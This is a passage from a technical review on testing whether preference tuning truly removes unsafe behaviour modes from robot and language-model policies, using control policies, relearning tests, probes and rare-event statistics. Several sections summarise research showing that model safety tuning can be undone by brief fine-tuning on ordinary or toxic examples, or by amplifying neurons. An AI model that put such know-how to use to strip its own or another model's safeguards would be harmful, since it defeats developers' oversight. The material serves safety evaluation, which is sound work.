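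Verma and colleagues tested tuning in 12 simulated tasks with explicit safety constraints, such as speed limits and hazards to avoid. The original trajectories came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, not from people. The researchers scored each run by adding up its violations and dividing the total by the permitted limit, so a score above 1 is unsafe. Before tuning, the average scores ranged from 1.89 to 9.81. After tuning, 11 of the 12 tasks scored below 1, though none reached zero. A walking robot's score fell from 9.81 to 0.03. The exception was a car driving in circles, which fell from 4.58 to 1.23.

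These averages imply cuts in cost of between 73% and more than 99%. The reported cut of 60 to 92% also covers catastrophic failures, so it probably uses a different measure. Neither figure measures how often an unsafe mode occurs. An average score of 0.3 could mean that every run uses 30% of its allowance, or that 97 runs in 100 score zero and the other three reach ten times the limit. The second case would be much more worrying on a pavement. For the walking robot, Verma and colleagues also plotted conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst runs and would separate these two cases.

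One of their comparison policies shows why a low rate doesn't prove removal. They trained it by imitation on the 100 preferred runs, all of which had stayed within the cost limit. On the five tasks with speed limits, it averaged between 3.2 and 5.2 times the permitted cost, while the preference-tuned policy, which had learned from unsafe runs, stayed below 0.4 times. Small errors probably carried the imitation policy into situations that the safe runs didn't cover. With so few runs to learn from, it isn't a fair filtered-data control, but it did break the limits without any unsafe runs to copy.

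### When reinforcement learning makes a mode disappear

The Sorting and Stacking results fit the idea that tuning makes an unwanted mode less common without removing it. The main evidence against this idea is from Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), who found in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* that ordinary reinforcement learning often leaves a policy with a single mode. They also proposed a way to prevent this.

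Their method begins by finding the modes that a policy already has, without any labels. It works through the policy's noise input. Fresh noise enters at every step of a run, so no single noise value corresponds to a whole way of acting. The method gets round this as follows:

1. At the start of a run, the software draws a code z, for example a number from 1 to 4, and keeps it for the whole run.
2. A steering network looks at the current situation and the code, and chooses the noise for the next action. The original policy stays frozen and turns this noise into an action as usual.
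3. A second network looks at where the robot has got to and guesses the code.
4. The steering network earns the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the probability that the second network gives to the true code in situation s, and p is the probability of getting that code by chance.

If the policy has several modes, the steering network gets the highest reward by linking each code to a different mode. If the policy has only one, every code leads to the same behaviour, the second network can do no better than chance, and the reward stays near zero. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the robot's situation, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Longhini and colleagues checked this on toy policies trained to reach one, two or four goals. The estimates were 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06, compared with theoretical maximums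 of 0, 0.69 and 1.39.

A tester could use this method to look for an unsafe mode that nobody had thought to label, but it can miss modes. In one test with four goals and four codes, the tuned policy kept only three of the goals, and two codes sometimes led to the same mode. Finding nothing unsafe is therefore only weak evidence that the policy has no unsafe mode.

The researchers measured collapse using known modes. They trained each policy with three random seeds, ran 1,024 episodes per trained policy, and calculated the entropy of the share of episodes in each mode. The reported entropy is 1 when the policy uses all modes equally and 0 when it uses only one. The table compares three ways of applying reinforcement learning to a diffusion policy: changing the policy's own weights, adding a small network that corrects its actions, and steering only its noise.

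| Task (number of modes) | Before | Weights changed | Corrections added | Noise steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a ball past an obstacle (2) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Lift a peg by either end (2) | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Find a route between obstacles (24) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Walk to one of four goals (4) | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Do kitchen tasks in any order (24) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

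For a task with two modes, an entropy of 0.05 means that the rarer one appears in roughly 0.6% of runs. Even if it appeared only once in 1,024 runs, the entropy would be about 0.01. For lifting the peg with added corrections, the entropy was 0.00 in all three training runs, so the robot never used the other end. In the obstacle task, the policy could complete 20 of the 24 routes at least 80% of the time before training, but only between one and about six afterwards.

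Reinforcement learning can make a mode so rare that a thousand runs wouldn't detect it. Theory predicts this collapse when there is no KL penalty. But Longhini and colleagues used task rewards instead of human preferences, so their results don't show how often preference tuning with a penalty would cause it. The ball-reaching task also shows that collapse isn't inevitable.

The mode that survives may be unsafe. In the obstacle task, the researchers suspect that training favoured the shorter routes. A delivery robot rewarded for speed might likewise keep squeezing past pedestrians and stop waiting for them. In the walking task, all four goals earned the same reward, yet noise steering ended with a single goal in every training run, so chance may decide which mode remains when rewards are equal.

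More importantly for the question of removal, two of the three methods never changed the original network. They add a correction network or a steering network to a frozen policy, which returns to its old mixture of modes without the addition. For the peg, a mode that never appeared in 1,024 runs would return to nearly half of all runs if the corrections were switched off. The zero count applies only to the combined system, because the original network still has the mode.

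When weights do change, no such switch exists, and the measurements don't show whether the lost modes are gone from the network or would return easily.

To prevent collapse, Longhini and colleagues add the code-guessing reward to the task reward. In the walking task, this raised the entropy under noise steering from 0.00 to 0.91. They regard losing modes as a fault, since a robot with several ways to do a job can adapt when one of them is blocked. But if one of the modes is unsafe, the code-guessing reward would also reward the policy for keeping it. A developer who uses such a method for safety would have to identify the unsafe mode and exclude it from that reward.

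### How many runs are enough?

A clean test is weaker evidence than it looks when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no occurrence in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time.

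The rule gives fairly loose limits for the experiments above. If the obstacle-avoiding arm of Vatsa and colleagues really made no right-hand passes in 100 runs, its rate could be as high as 3%. With 20 runs, as in their Stacking task, the limit is about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). With the 1,024 runs of Longhini and colleagues, it falls to 0.29% for each trained policy. That is a demanding test by the standards of robotics research, but at that rate a fleet that passes pedestrians 50,000 times a day could still make up to 146 close passes daily.

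Strong tuning is predicted to reduce a behaviour that began at 20% to a true rate of 0.062%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour 94% of the time, and even a test of 1,024 runs would miss it about half the time. To bound the rate at 0.062%, a tester needs about 4,840 runs in which the behaviour never occurs. If each run takes a minute, that is 81 hours of driving, which is easy to do in a simulator but slow on a pavement.

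A policy whose true rate is exactly 0.062% has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 4,840 runs without an occurrence. A policy would need a true rate of about 1 in 46,000 to pass nine times out of ten. If the behaviour occurs once, the data are still usable, but the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need roughly 7,650 runs to support the same claim. The tester must not fix the fault, run the test again and report only the clean set.

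The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the use that the claim is about. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, a thousand runs from one starting position are the same run repeated. A bound on the average rate also doesn't limit the rate in each situation. To show that the rate is below 0.3% at each of four kinds of junction, the tester needs about 1,000 clean runs at each, or 4,000 in total.

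### Cheaper ways to estimate a rare behaviour

Rare-event simulation makes the behaviour more frequent in the test and then corrects the estimate for the increase. One form is importance sampling. Suppose 1% of encounters happen on crowded pavements, and the robot cuts close in 6% of those and never elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.06%, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain about six close passes, too few for a precise estimate. If the tester makes half of the simulated encounters crowded, the same number of runs would contain about 300. Crowded encounters are then 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each close pass counts as one fiftieth. The estimate is still 0.06%, but its typical error falls from about 40% of its value to about 6%.

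This works only if the tester has correctly guessed which situations are dangerous. If the robot also cuts close to people in wheelchairs, but the simulator has none, the estimate will be precise but too low. The tester must also know how common crowds are in real use, because any error in that figure carries over to the estimate.

Another form, called splitting, divides the event into stages. The tester might find that one run in 10 comes within two metres of a pedestrian. The tester then restarts many simulations from those moments and finds that one in 10 comes within one metre. When simulations are restarted from there, one in 16 comes within half a metre. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 1,600, or about 0.062%. With 500 runs at each stage, this takes 1,500 runs. The same number of ordinary test runs would produce, on average, about one pass within half a metre.

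Splitting suits dangers that build up gradually better than it suits a policy that picks a mode at the outset. In the ball-reaching task of Longhini and colleagues, for example, the robot commits to one side at the start. If the delivery robot commits to squeezing past while the pedestrian is still ten metres away, restarting the simulation at two metres only repeats that decision. The tester would have to start runs from before the decision, and would again need many of them if the decision is rare.

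Testers can sometimes read the behaviour's probability directly from the policy instead of waiting for the behaviour to occur. If a policy with action tokens gives a sharp turn towards the pedestrian a probability of 0.2%, a tester can see this in one check, while random sampling would need hundreds of runs to show a single turn.

But an unsafe behaviour usually involves more than one movement. Jelley and colleagues' agent chooses a setting for 12 buttons and two joysticks ten times a second, so a ten-second run to a jumppad involves about 100 choices. Far too many sequences lead to the same pad to add up all their probabilities. A practical compromise is to force the first unsafe movement and then let the policy continue. If 30% of these runs end in a close pass, and the policy had a 0.2% chance of making the forced movement, this route to a close pass has a probability of about 0.06%. Routes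 that begin with other movements need their own estimates.

With a diffusion or flow policy, a tester can do something similar from a single recorded observation, by drawing thousands of actions with fresh noise and counting how many begin an unsafe manoeuvre. Longhini and colleagues used repeated draws of this kind to plot the first moves of their toy policies. No robot or simulator has to run, so 10,000 draws may take less time than a few full rollouts. The count covers only the observations the tester chose, so it will miss an unsafe mode that starts in some other situation.

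## Tell a stored behaviour from a newly learned one

Suppose the delivery company retrains its tuned robot on 500 clips of driving through snow, none of which shows a pedestrian, and the robot then starts passing too close to people. The old habit may have survived tuning, and the retraining may have disturbed whatever was suppressing it. The clips may instead have taught the robot to drive close to objects, perhaps because the operators kept near walls to stay on cleared ground. Or the robot may steer less accurately than before and miss its intended path by half a metre.

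The company needs to know which of these happened. If the clips taught the behaviour, replacing them should fix it. If the behaviour was there all along, any later update might bring it back, and earlier clean tests are weak evidence that the next version is safe.

Watching the runs helps a little. A robot that steers badly will also clip kerbs when nobody is near, whereas one that copied the hurried operators may show their recognisable style, such as speeding up to squeeze past. But a robot could also have learned to squeeze past neatly from the snow clips. To tell a stored behaviour from a newly learned one, the tester needs a policy that never had the habit for comparison.

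### Put three policies through the same change

The tester takes the reference policy, the tuned policy and a filtered-data control, retrains each on the same 500 clips with the same settings, and counts close passes in 1,000 encounters. These invented figures show two possible results:

| Policy | Before retraining | After, if the habit was stored | After, if the clips taught it |
|---|---|---|---|
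| Reference policy | 20% | 19% | 25% |
| Tuned policy | 0.1% | 6% | 6% |
| Filtered-data control | 0% | 0.2% | 6% |

If the control makes 2 close passes and the tuned policy makes 60, most of the 60 must come from what the tuned policy learned from the original demonstrations, because the clips alone can't explain them. If both make 60, the clips or plain incompetence can explain the result. The tuned policy might still have the old habit, but this test gives no evidence of it.

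The reference policy shows how much of the habit could have returned. If the retraining had cut the reference policy's rate from 20% to 7%, a tuned policy at 6% would have recovered nearly all of the habit that survives this retraining.

Two close passes in 1,000 encounters are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which is still far below 6%. But retraining also involves chance, so the tester should repeat it with several random seeds.

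The control should also go through preference tuning. Otherwise, the gap between it and the tuned policy might arise because tuning makes any policy easier to disturb. But the preference pairs include rejected clips of close passing, which were meant to be kept out of the control's training. A tester could therefore train two controls, one with those pairs and one without.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this kind of comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They used several published methods to make a classifier forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and its accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. They then trained it further on only the remaining pictures. With many of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures returned to nearly 100%, while a control never trained on them stayed at 50%.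 Both were trained on the same remaining pictures, so the difference must come from the classifier's earlier training on the forgotten ones.

The forgetting methods behaved much like the control on typical aeroplanes, because a network can recognise an ordinary aeroplane it hasn't seen before. For the same reason, the comparison is of little use for an unsafe act that a carefully trained robot would often produce anyway, such as braking slightly late.

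### Measure how fast each policy relearns the behaviour

Retraining on harmless data may not bring back a stored habit. In a more demanding test, the tester trains the tuned policy and the control on the unsafe behaviour itself and counts how many clips or training steps each needs to reach a chosen rate, such as 2% close passes. The tester should record the whole learning curve, because after enough clips both robots will make close passes constantly and the difference between them will disappear.

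Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this measure on language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same with arithmetic, where the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

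They also trained a third model, from random weights, to reproduce the control's outputs. It relearned about as slowly as the control. Copying the outputs therefore doesn't make a model relearn quickly, so the bilingual model's speed must come from something left in its weights.

This is strong evidence against judging removal by output rates alone. The size of the effect may not carry over to robots, though, because Korean made up half of that model's training data, and a habit seen in only 3% of encounters may leave much less behind.

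*Forget About It* (2025) shows how easily a comparison of outputs can suggest that a behaviour has been removed. It trained a language model on one task and then on a series of others. After 2,000 steps, the model's loss on the first task was of the same order as that of a model that had never seen the task. That second model is the right control, but without a relearning test, the comparison can't rule out the kind of difference that Lee, Foote and colleagues found.

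The opposite gap, a relearning test without a control, is common in work on preference tuning. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used DPO to make two language models less toxic and then trained them further. An automated tool scored their text from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After 1,000 harmless examples | After 10 toxic examples |
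|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.357 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

In GPT-2 medium, ten toxic examples restored almost half of the lost toxicity, while a thousand harmless ones restored very little. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model toxicity from scratch, but confirming this would require testing them on a model that had never learned toxic text. In Gemma-2B, harmless and toxic examples had the same effect, so the effect is hard to attribute to learning from the toxic ones.

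### What can spoil the comparison

Retraining can teach a model to answer questions that aren't in the retraining data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, although the model predated the questions and couldn't have stored anything about them. The questions apparently shared patterns that gave away the answers. A tester without a control could have mistaken this rise for recovered knowledge.

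Feng and colleagues therefore recommend tests that add as little information as possible. They raise the same concern about inputs optimised by computer search. By their estimate, a 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the answers to more than half of a 1,300-question test. The control should receive any optimised input too.

The format of the retraining data can also hide a stored behaviour. In their experiments, models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. Someone testing a robot might retrain it with clips from an unfamiliar camera angle, not see the behaviour return, and wrongly conclude that it is gone.

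Another problem is that deleting demonstrations removes skill along with the habit. If the operators who passed close to people were also the best in crowds, the control might stall on crowded pavements. It would then make too few close passes, and the tester would overestimate how much of the habit the tuned policy had stored. Replacing the deleted clips with clips of careful passes through equally dense crowds would help, as would counting only encounters in which the robot got past.

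Modes also overlap. If the company deletes every pass closer than 50 centimetres, the control still learns from passes at 55 and needs only a small adjustment to pass at 45. It may then relearn almost as fast as the tuned policy, which would make a stored habit look newly learned. Close passes that the labellers miss have a similar effect, because they stay in the control's training data. The tester could repeat the comparison with a stricter cut-off and check whether the gap in relearning speed grows.

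It is also safer to count at several points during retraining, because a single count could fall while a stored behaviour is temporarily hidden. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), language models trained on new facts stopped recalling old ones, then recalled them later in the same training run without being trained on them again. The new training had shifted the internal representations of all the old facts together, which hid the facts without erasing them. With different new facts, the old ones faded steadily instead.

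The largest practical obstacle is the amount of computation the control requires. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes the gold standard as comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted data, but considers retraining computationally infeasible for modern large language models. A large VLA has much the same problem, since it starts from a large vision-language model and learns from huge collections of demonstrations.

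*FIT to Forget* (2026) uses a substitute that takes less compute. It adds artificial material during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the first stage, and fine-tunes a second model without the part to be forgotten. A robot developer could do this with a harmless marker habit, such as always passing people on the left. This would test whether the developer's tuning method removes a habit learned late in training. A habit from the first stage might be harder to remove, because more of the policy's other behaviour depends on it.

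### The comparison on robots, cars and game agents

No published study appears to have put all three policies through the same change for a robot, a driving system or a game agent. The closest is *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026), which tries to remove chosen behaviours from robot VLAs by editing the parts that handle vision, language and action. Ranjan and Polyzou compare their method with four other forgetting methods, but not with a policy retrained without the unwanted data.

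One of their tests shows why the missing control matters. They rounded the robot model's weights to 4 bits, as developers do to fit a model onto cheaper hardware. The rate of safety violations rose from 5% to 8% for their method, and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent, which trains the policy to get the unwanted actions wrong. Some of the old behaviour may have returned, but some of the new violations under gradient ascent may have been clumsiness, because that policy was already completing only 40% of its tasks, compared with 78% for theirs. A control with equally rounded weights would help to distinguish returning behaviour from clumsiness. Ranjan and Polyzou leave to future work whether their method removes knowledge or suppresses its expression.

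Training a comparison policy from scratch is practical in simulation. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) did so for a sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks, although it studied the loss of useful skills. The full comparison would be easy to try on the obstacle-avoiding arm of Vatsa and colleagues. A researcher could delete the demonstrations in which the arm passes the obstacle on the right, train a control policy on the rest, and see whether it learns to pass on the right more slowly than the tuned policy.

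### What preference tuning changes inside a network

Without a control, researchers can still look for traces of the old behaviour inside the network. The main body of the game agent's network was frozen during tuning, so most of what produced the old behaviour is certainly still there. When tuning can change all the weights, researchers have to check whether it is.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO reduces toxic text in GPT-2 medium. Each layer of this model has thousands of neurons that add to a running internal state. When the state matches a neuron's key, the neuron switches on and adds its value. The researchers found neurons whose values push the model towards insults and swearing. DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these neurons almost unchanged. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the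 internal state so that it no longer matched their keys well. When the researchers multiplied seven of the keys by ten, the score rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

They concluded that DPO bypasses the capability without removing it. Their experiment shows that the old components remained and could still work. But they restored the capability deliberately, by multiplying keys by ten, so the experiment doesn't show how easily ordinary retraining would restore it.

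In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later disputed where the change happens. In four original models, including GPT-2 medium, they set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so the net improvement was small.

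Yang and colleagues nevertheless agree that the harmful capability survives, and describe it as "thinly masked". They infer this from how small and widespread the changes from tuning are, which is plausible but indirect evidence. Small changes could still be hard to reverse if they reinforce one another.

Sepahvand and colleagues also found that DPO made small, diffuse changes, and one of their attacks tests whether the detour is simple. In each layer, they calculated the average difference between the original and tuned models' activations on toxic text, then removed that direction from the tuned model's activations. If DPO had only added one fixed shift per layer, this should have restored most of the toxicity. It restored about 31% of the lost toxicity in GPT-2 medium and less than 2% in Gemma-2B. The detour therefore seems more complicated than a single shift per layer, at least in Gemma-2B.

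Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference policy keeps the weight changes small. It may not, because it acts on the model's outputs and would allow large weight changes that don't affect them. Small changes may still be a sign that forgetting won't last, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that forgetting was more durable in classifiers whose weights had moved further from the original. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same holds for preference-tuned robots.

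### What a probe can prove

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activity, for example to predict whether the robot is about to come within half a metre of someone. If it predicts well, the activity contains that information in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but this does not show that the policy will act on it. Feature analysis, which breaks the activity down into many candidate concepts, has the same limitation.

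In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues took a chat model that refused every harmful test request and trained it on 100 ordinary examples. It then complied with about 60% of the harmful requests. The model's refusal signal was still readable and grew stronger through the later layers, but a compliance signal overtook it. Someone who looked only at the refusal signal would have expected the model to refuse.

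Guo and colleagues tested what controlled the answer by copying internal activity from the refusing model into the complying one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the last layer's activity restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. The last layer feeds almost directly into the output, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. But patching does test cause and effect, which a probe alone cannot do.

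A direction that influences a behaviour may be only part of the behaviour's cause. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified an internal direction that tracked which option a model preferred. Pushing the model's activity along this direction affected its choices, but deleting the direction left 98% to 99% of them unchanged, and deleting random directions changed more choices than that. The simplest explanation is that the model computes its choices in many places at once. If a robot's unsafe habit is spread out in the same way, deleting the direction a probe finds would do little to remove the habit.

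*The Value Axis* (2026) found a similar mismatch for an internal direction that ranks options as better or worse. Training models with DPO to avoid certain words slightly raised the share of cases in which this direction ranked the avoided word lowest, from 21.9% to 27.3%. Steering an option in the prompt along this direction did not make the model choose it more often, so the ranking is a poor guide to what the model will do.

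A probe is more useful if the tester also trains one on the filtered-data control. If both probes predict close passes equally well, they are probably just detecting the distance to the pedestrian. If only the tuned policy's probe predicts them, the policy may retain something specific to the hurried operators. The tester would then have to run the robot, alter the activity that the probe detects, and see whether the robot starts to squeeze past.

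## Test in surroundings absent from the tuning data

Preference data usually cover fewer situations than the demonstrations do. The delivery company got its demonstrations from operators who were delivering meals anyway. To get comparisons, it must run the policy, cut the runs into clips and pay reviewers. Li and colleagues note that feedback on physical runs is expensive to collect. So the robot may have learned from its operators to squeeze past people outside schools, even though no reviewer ever compared clips recorded there.

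### How the old odds return

The g in the odds formula can vary between situations. A g of 6 cut the habit's share from 20% to 0.062%. If g is only 0.5 outside the school, the robot will squeeze past in about 13% of encounters there, with the same weights that did well elsewhere. At a g of zero, the rate would return to 20%. A negative g is possible, for example if the preferred clips happened to show brisker driving. At a g of −1, the rate would be 40%, twice what it was before tuning.

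If 1% of encounters happen outside schools, a g of 0.5 there raises the overall rate of close passes only from 0.062% to 0.19%, but about two thirds of close passes then happen outside schools.

To measure g in a new place, the tester has to run both the reference policy and the tuned policy there. The logarithm of the ratio of the reference policy's odds of squeezing past to the tuned policy's odds is g for that place. If the operators hurried more outside schools, the reference policy might squeeze past in half of all encounters there. With g still at 6, the tuned policy would do so in 0.25% of encounters, four times its rate in familiar surroundings, even though the preference had carried over perfectly.

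A deployed robot usually runs the tuned weights without the reward model. In situations that tuning never reached, g is therefore a side effect of weight changes made for other situations. If reinforcement learning reached a situation that no reviewer judged, g depends on the reward model's estimates.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways such guesses go wrong. A learned reward may fit the examples but miss the reason behind them. If a person always keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Or the reward may be right about familiar objects but give an arbitrary score to a new one. Both could happen to the delivery robot. Clips of walking adults might teach it to keep clear of tall upright shapes but not of small children or people in wheelchairs, and a night-time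 camera image might get a more or less random score.

### Lost preference or lost skill

As after retraining, extra close passes in a new place may be steering errors, not the old habit. In these invented figures, two places have the same number of close passes but different faults:

| Place | Reference policy squeezes past | Tuned policy squeezes past | Tuned policy comes too close by mistake | Tuned policy stalls |
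|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets used for tuning | 20% | 0.06% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Outside a school | 20% | 13% | 0.1% | 1% |
| In snow | 18% | 0.1% | 13% | 25% |

Outside the school, the robot still follows its intended path well but no longer avoids squeezing past, so the company needs preference comparisons from schools. In snow, it still rarely chooses to squeeze past, but it often misses its intended path and needs more practice.

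To fill in such a table, the tester runs the reference policy in the same place as the tuned policy, sorts its runs into modes, and notes each mode's features, such as the robot's speed beside the pedestrian and how far ahead it commits to a path. The tester then compares the tuned policy's failed runs with those modes. A tuned run that speeds up ten metres away and holds a straight line matches the operators' squeeze. A run that wobbles into the pedestrian's space after aiming wide matches none of the modes. A filtered-data control in the same place would show how many apparent matches arise without the habit.

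Some failures happen when a policy uses a mode that worked until the surroundings changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under another object, either by sliding it or by picking it up and moving it first. Twice as many demonstrations showed sliding. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, a diffusion policy slid the bin every time and always failed. The delivery robot could fail in the same way if it brakes normally on ice. The policy never picked up the bin, although a third of the demonstrations showed that method. The reference policy's runs may likewise not reveal every mode, so the tester should look for modes in the recordings too.

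Robots can also become less safe in new surroundings without having unsafe demonstrations to imitate. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a VLA that generates its actions by flow, on simulated household tasks, using only demonstrations that broke no safety rule. In one group of tasks, the robot had to close a jar before lifting it. Moving the objects raised violations from 39% to 67% of the runs in which the robot touched a relevant object. Lost skill seems a likelier cause than imitation of unsafe behaviour, although π0.5 had also learned from other data beforehand.

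After the objects were moved, violations in the jar tasks fell slightly, from 38% to 35% of all runs. But the robot touched a relevant object in only 40 of 78 runs, down from 77 before the move. A tester who counted every run would have concluded that moving the objects made the robot a little safer.

### Tests on tuned robots

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, used DPO to make π0.5 safer and then tested its safety from new starting positions. In ten simulated tasks, a robot arm had to put a black bowl on a plate. It nearly always succeeded, but it sometimes pushed another object aside on the way. The researchers recorded eight runs from each of 200 starting positions and paired safe successes with unsafe ones from the same position. In 200 test runs from other positions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs.

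That corresponds to a g of only about 0.55, and the average covers large differences between tasks:

| Task | Preference pairs | Unsafe successes before tuning | Unsafe successes after tuning (three training runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on a small dish | 222 | 15 of 20 | 5, 6 and 8 of 20 |
| Bowl beside a cookie box | 138 | 9 of 20 | 4, 6 and 8 of 20 |
| Task 4 | 92 | 1 of 20 | 2, 1 and 2 of 20 |
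| Task 1 | 46 | 3 of 20 | 0, 1 and 1 of 20 |
| Other six tasks | 109 | 1 of 120 | 0, 2 and 3 of 120 |

For the bowl on the dish, g was about 1.9, and for the bowl beside the cookie box it was about 0.65. One likely reason is how the researchers formed the pairs. From three starting positions in the cookie-box task, the robot never succeeded safely, so its unsafe successes had no safe partner. Across all tasks, 32 of the 202 unsafe successes were left out of the preference data for this reason. The preference data therefore lacked examples from the positions where the unsafe behaviour was most consistent.

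Fan and colleagues also tried a shorter training run that drew on all pairs equally, so that 37% came from the task with the dish. Unsafe successes in that task fell from 15 to 6, but they rose from 9 to 11 in the cookie-box task and from 1 to 5 in task 4. These counts are small, and the training runs differed in other ways too, but there is no sign here that what the robot learned in one task spread to similar ones. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to other sets of tasks or other kinds of violation.

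New colours and lighting can be enough to undo safety training that doesn't use preferences. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested SafeVLA, which uses reinforcement learning with a limit on safety costs. In one navigation task, the new colours and lighting raised its average safety cost from 14.6 to 22.7, about the same as for a robot without safety training in the familiar scene (22.2). Its success rate fell only from 34% to 30%, but that rate counts only runs without a violation, so it doesn't show how much skill the robot kept.

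*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured completed tasks, not unsafe acts. In its method, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into difficulty. Training then makes the person's corrections more likely, and the ten actions before each takeover less likely, than under the reference policy. The method does not need matched pairs of desirable and undesirable actions, which are hard to collect because a robot can rarely return to exactly the same position and try again.

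In simulation, they moved a peg, changed a white background to grey, or gave red blocks a wooden texture. They then trained each policy on 20 runs from the changed scenes and 20 original demonstrations. The table gives average success rates over three tasks:

| Training method | Changed scenes | Original scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| DAgger (imitation) | 22.7% | 30.7% |
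| Sirius (imitation) | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| TPO (preferences over whole runs) | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO (desirable and undesirable actions) | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 28.0% | 45.3% |

Most methods improved little in the changed scenes, even when trained on runs from those scenes, and DPO did worse than no further training. On the original tasks, the preference methods lost less performance than imitation did, or improved. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the pull towards the reference policy, which might also help preserve an unsafe habit.

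### The case that preferences carry over

A learned preference could apply well beyond the tuning data because a network uses many of the same weights in different situations. If the delivery robot recognises people by the same internal features on every street, training it to keep its distance on one street should affect its behaviour on the others.

Xia and colleagues' test on a real robot gives some support for this. The robot had to fit a square piece onto a peg. Tuning raised its success rate from 65% to 85% in the ordinary scene, from 25% to 55% both with the peg moved and with a peg of another colour, and from 10% to 30% with a different tablecloth. It multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in the ordinary scene and by 3.7 to 3.9 in the changed ones, so the benefit did not shrink. However, each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the paper does not report whether the tuning data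 included the changed scenes.

Amin and colleagues show that a reward can carry over to new objects if the robot has a description of what the person wanted. Their system asks a language model to infer the intent, such as "pack art supplies", from preferred and other behaviour. It then treats new objects like training objects that served the same purpose, such as modelling clay like a paintbrush. In simulated tests with more than 50 unseen objects, it picked the preferred path more often than the next-best method, by 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. But the robot planned in the new scene using a reward learned from demonstrations, and a tuned policy normally has no reward to use there.

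Preference tuning can also produce behaviour that the original policy rarely showed. In *PrefPI* (2026), repeated feedback made π0.5 about 25% to 38% faster within 400 runs, and its movements were largely outside the region the original policy had used. The more aggressive changes lowered task success by 20% to 30%. This is evidence that tuning can do more than choose among demonstrated behaviours, but it doesn't show that a preference learned on one street holds on another.

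The evidence for carry-over is therefore strongest for small changes, such as new starting positions. Moving robots to another city is a much larger change, and a company that does so should assume, until it has tested them there, that g may shrink.

### A plan for testing under shift

The tester should begin with situations that the demonstrations cover and the preference data don't, because the robot has learned to squeeze past pedestrians there and may not have been trained against it. One way to find these situations is to label every demonstration and preference clip by street type, light, weather, crowding and kind of pedestrian. The tester then looks for combinations that have close passes in the demonstrations but few preference pairs comparing a close pass with a safe one.

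The tester can also replay each recorded close pass to both policies and compare how likely each policy is to choose the operator's action. If tuning hardly lowered that probability, g is probably small in that situation, and the tester should run the robot there. This check can't reveal hazards absent from the recordings.

A computer search may help find failures in rare situations. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains an adversary to control other traffic and create rare but plausible situations. The search found near-collisions, as well as cases in which the tested car stalled at junctions or left its route. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

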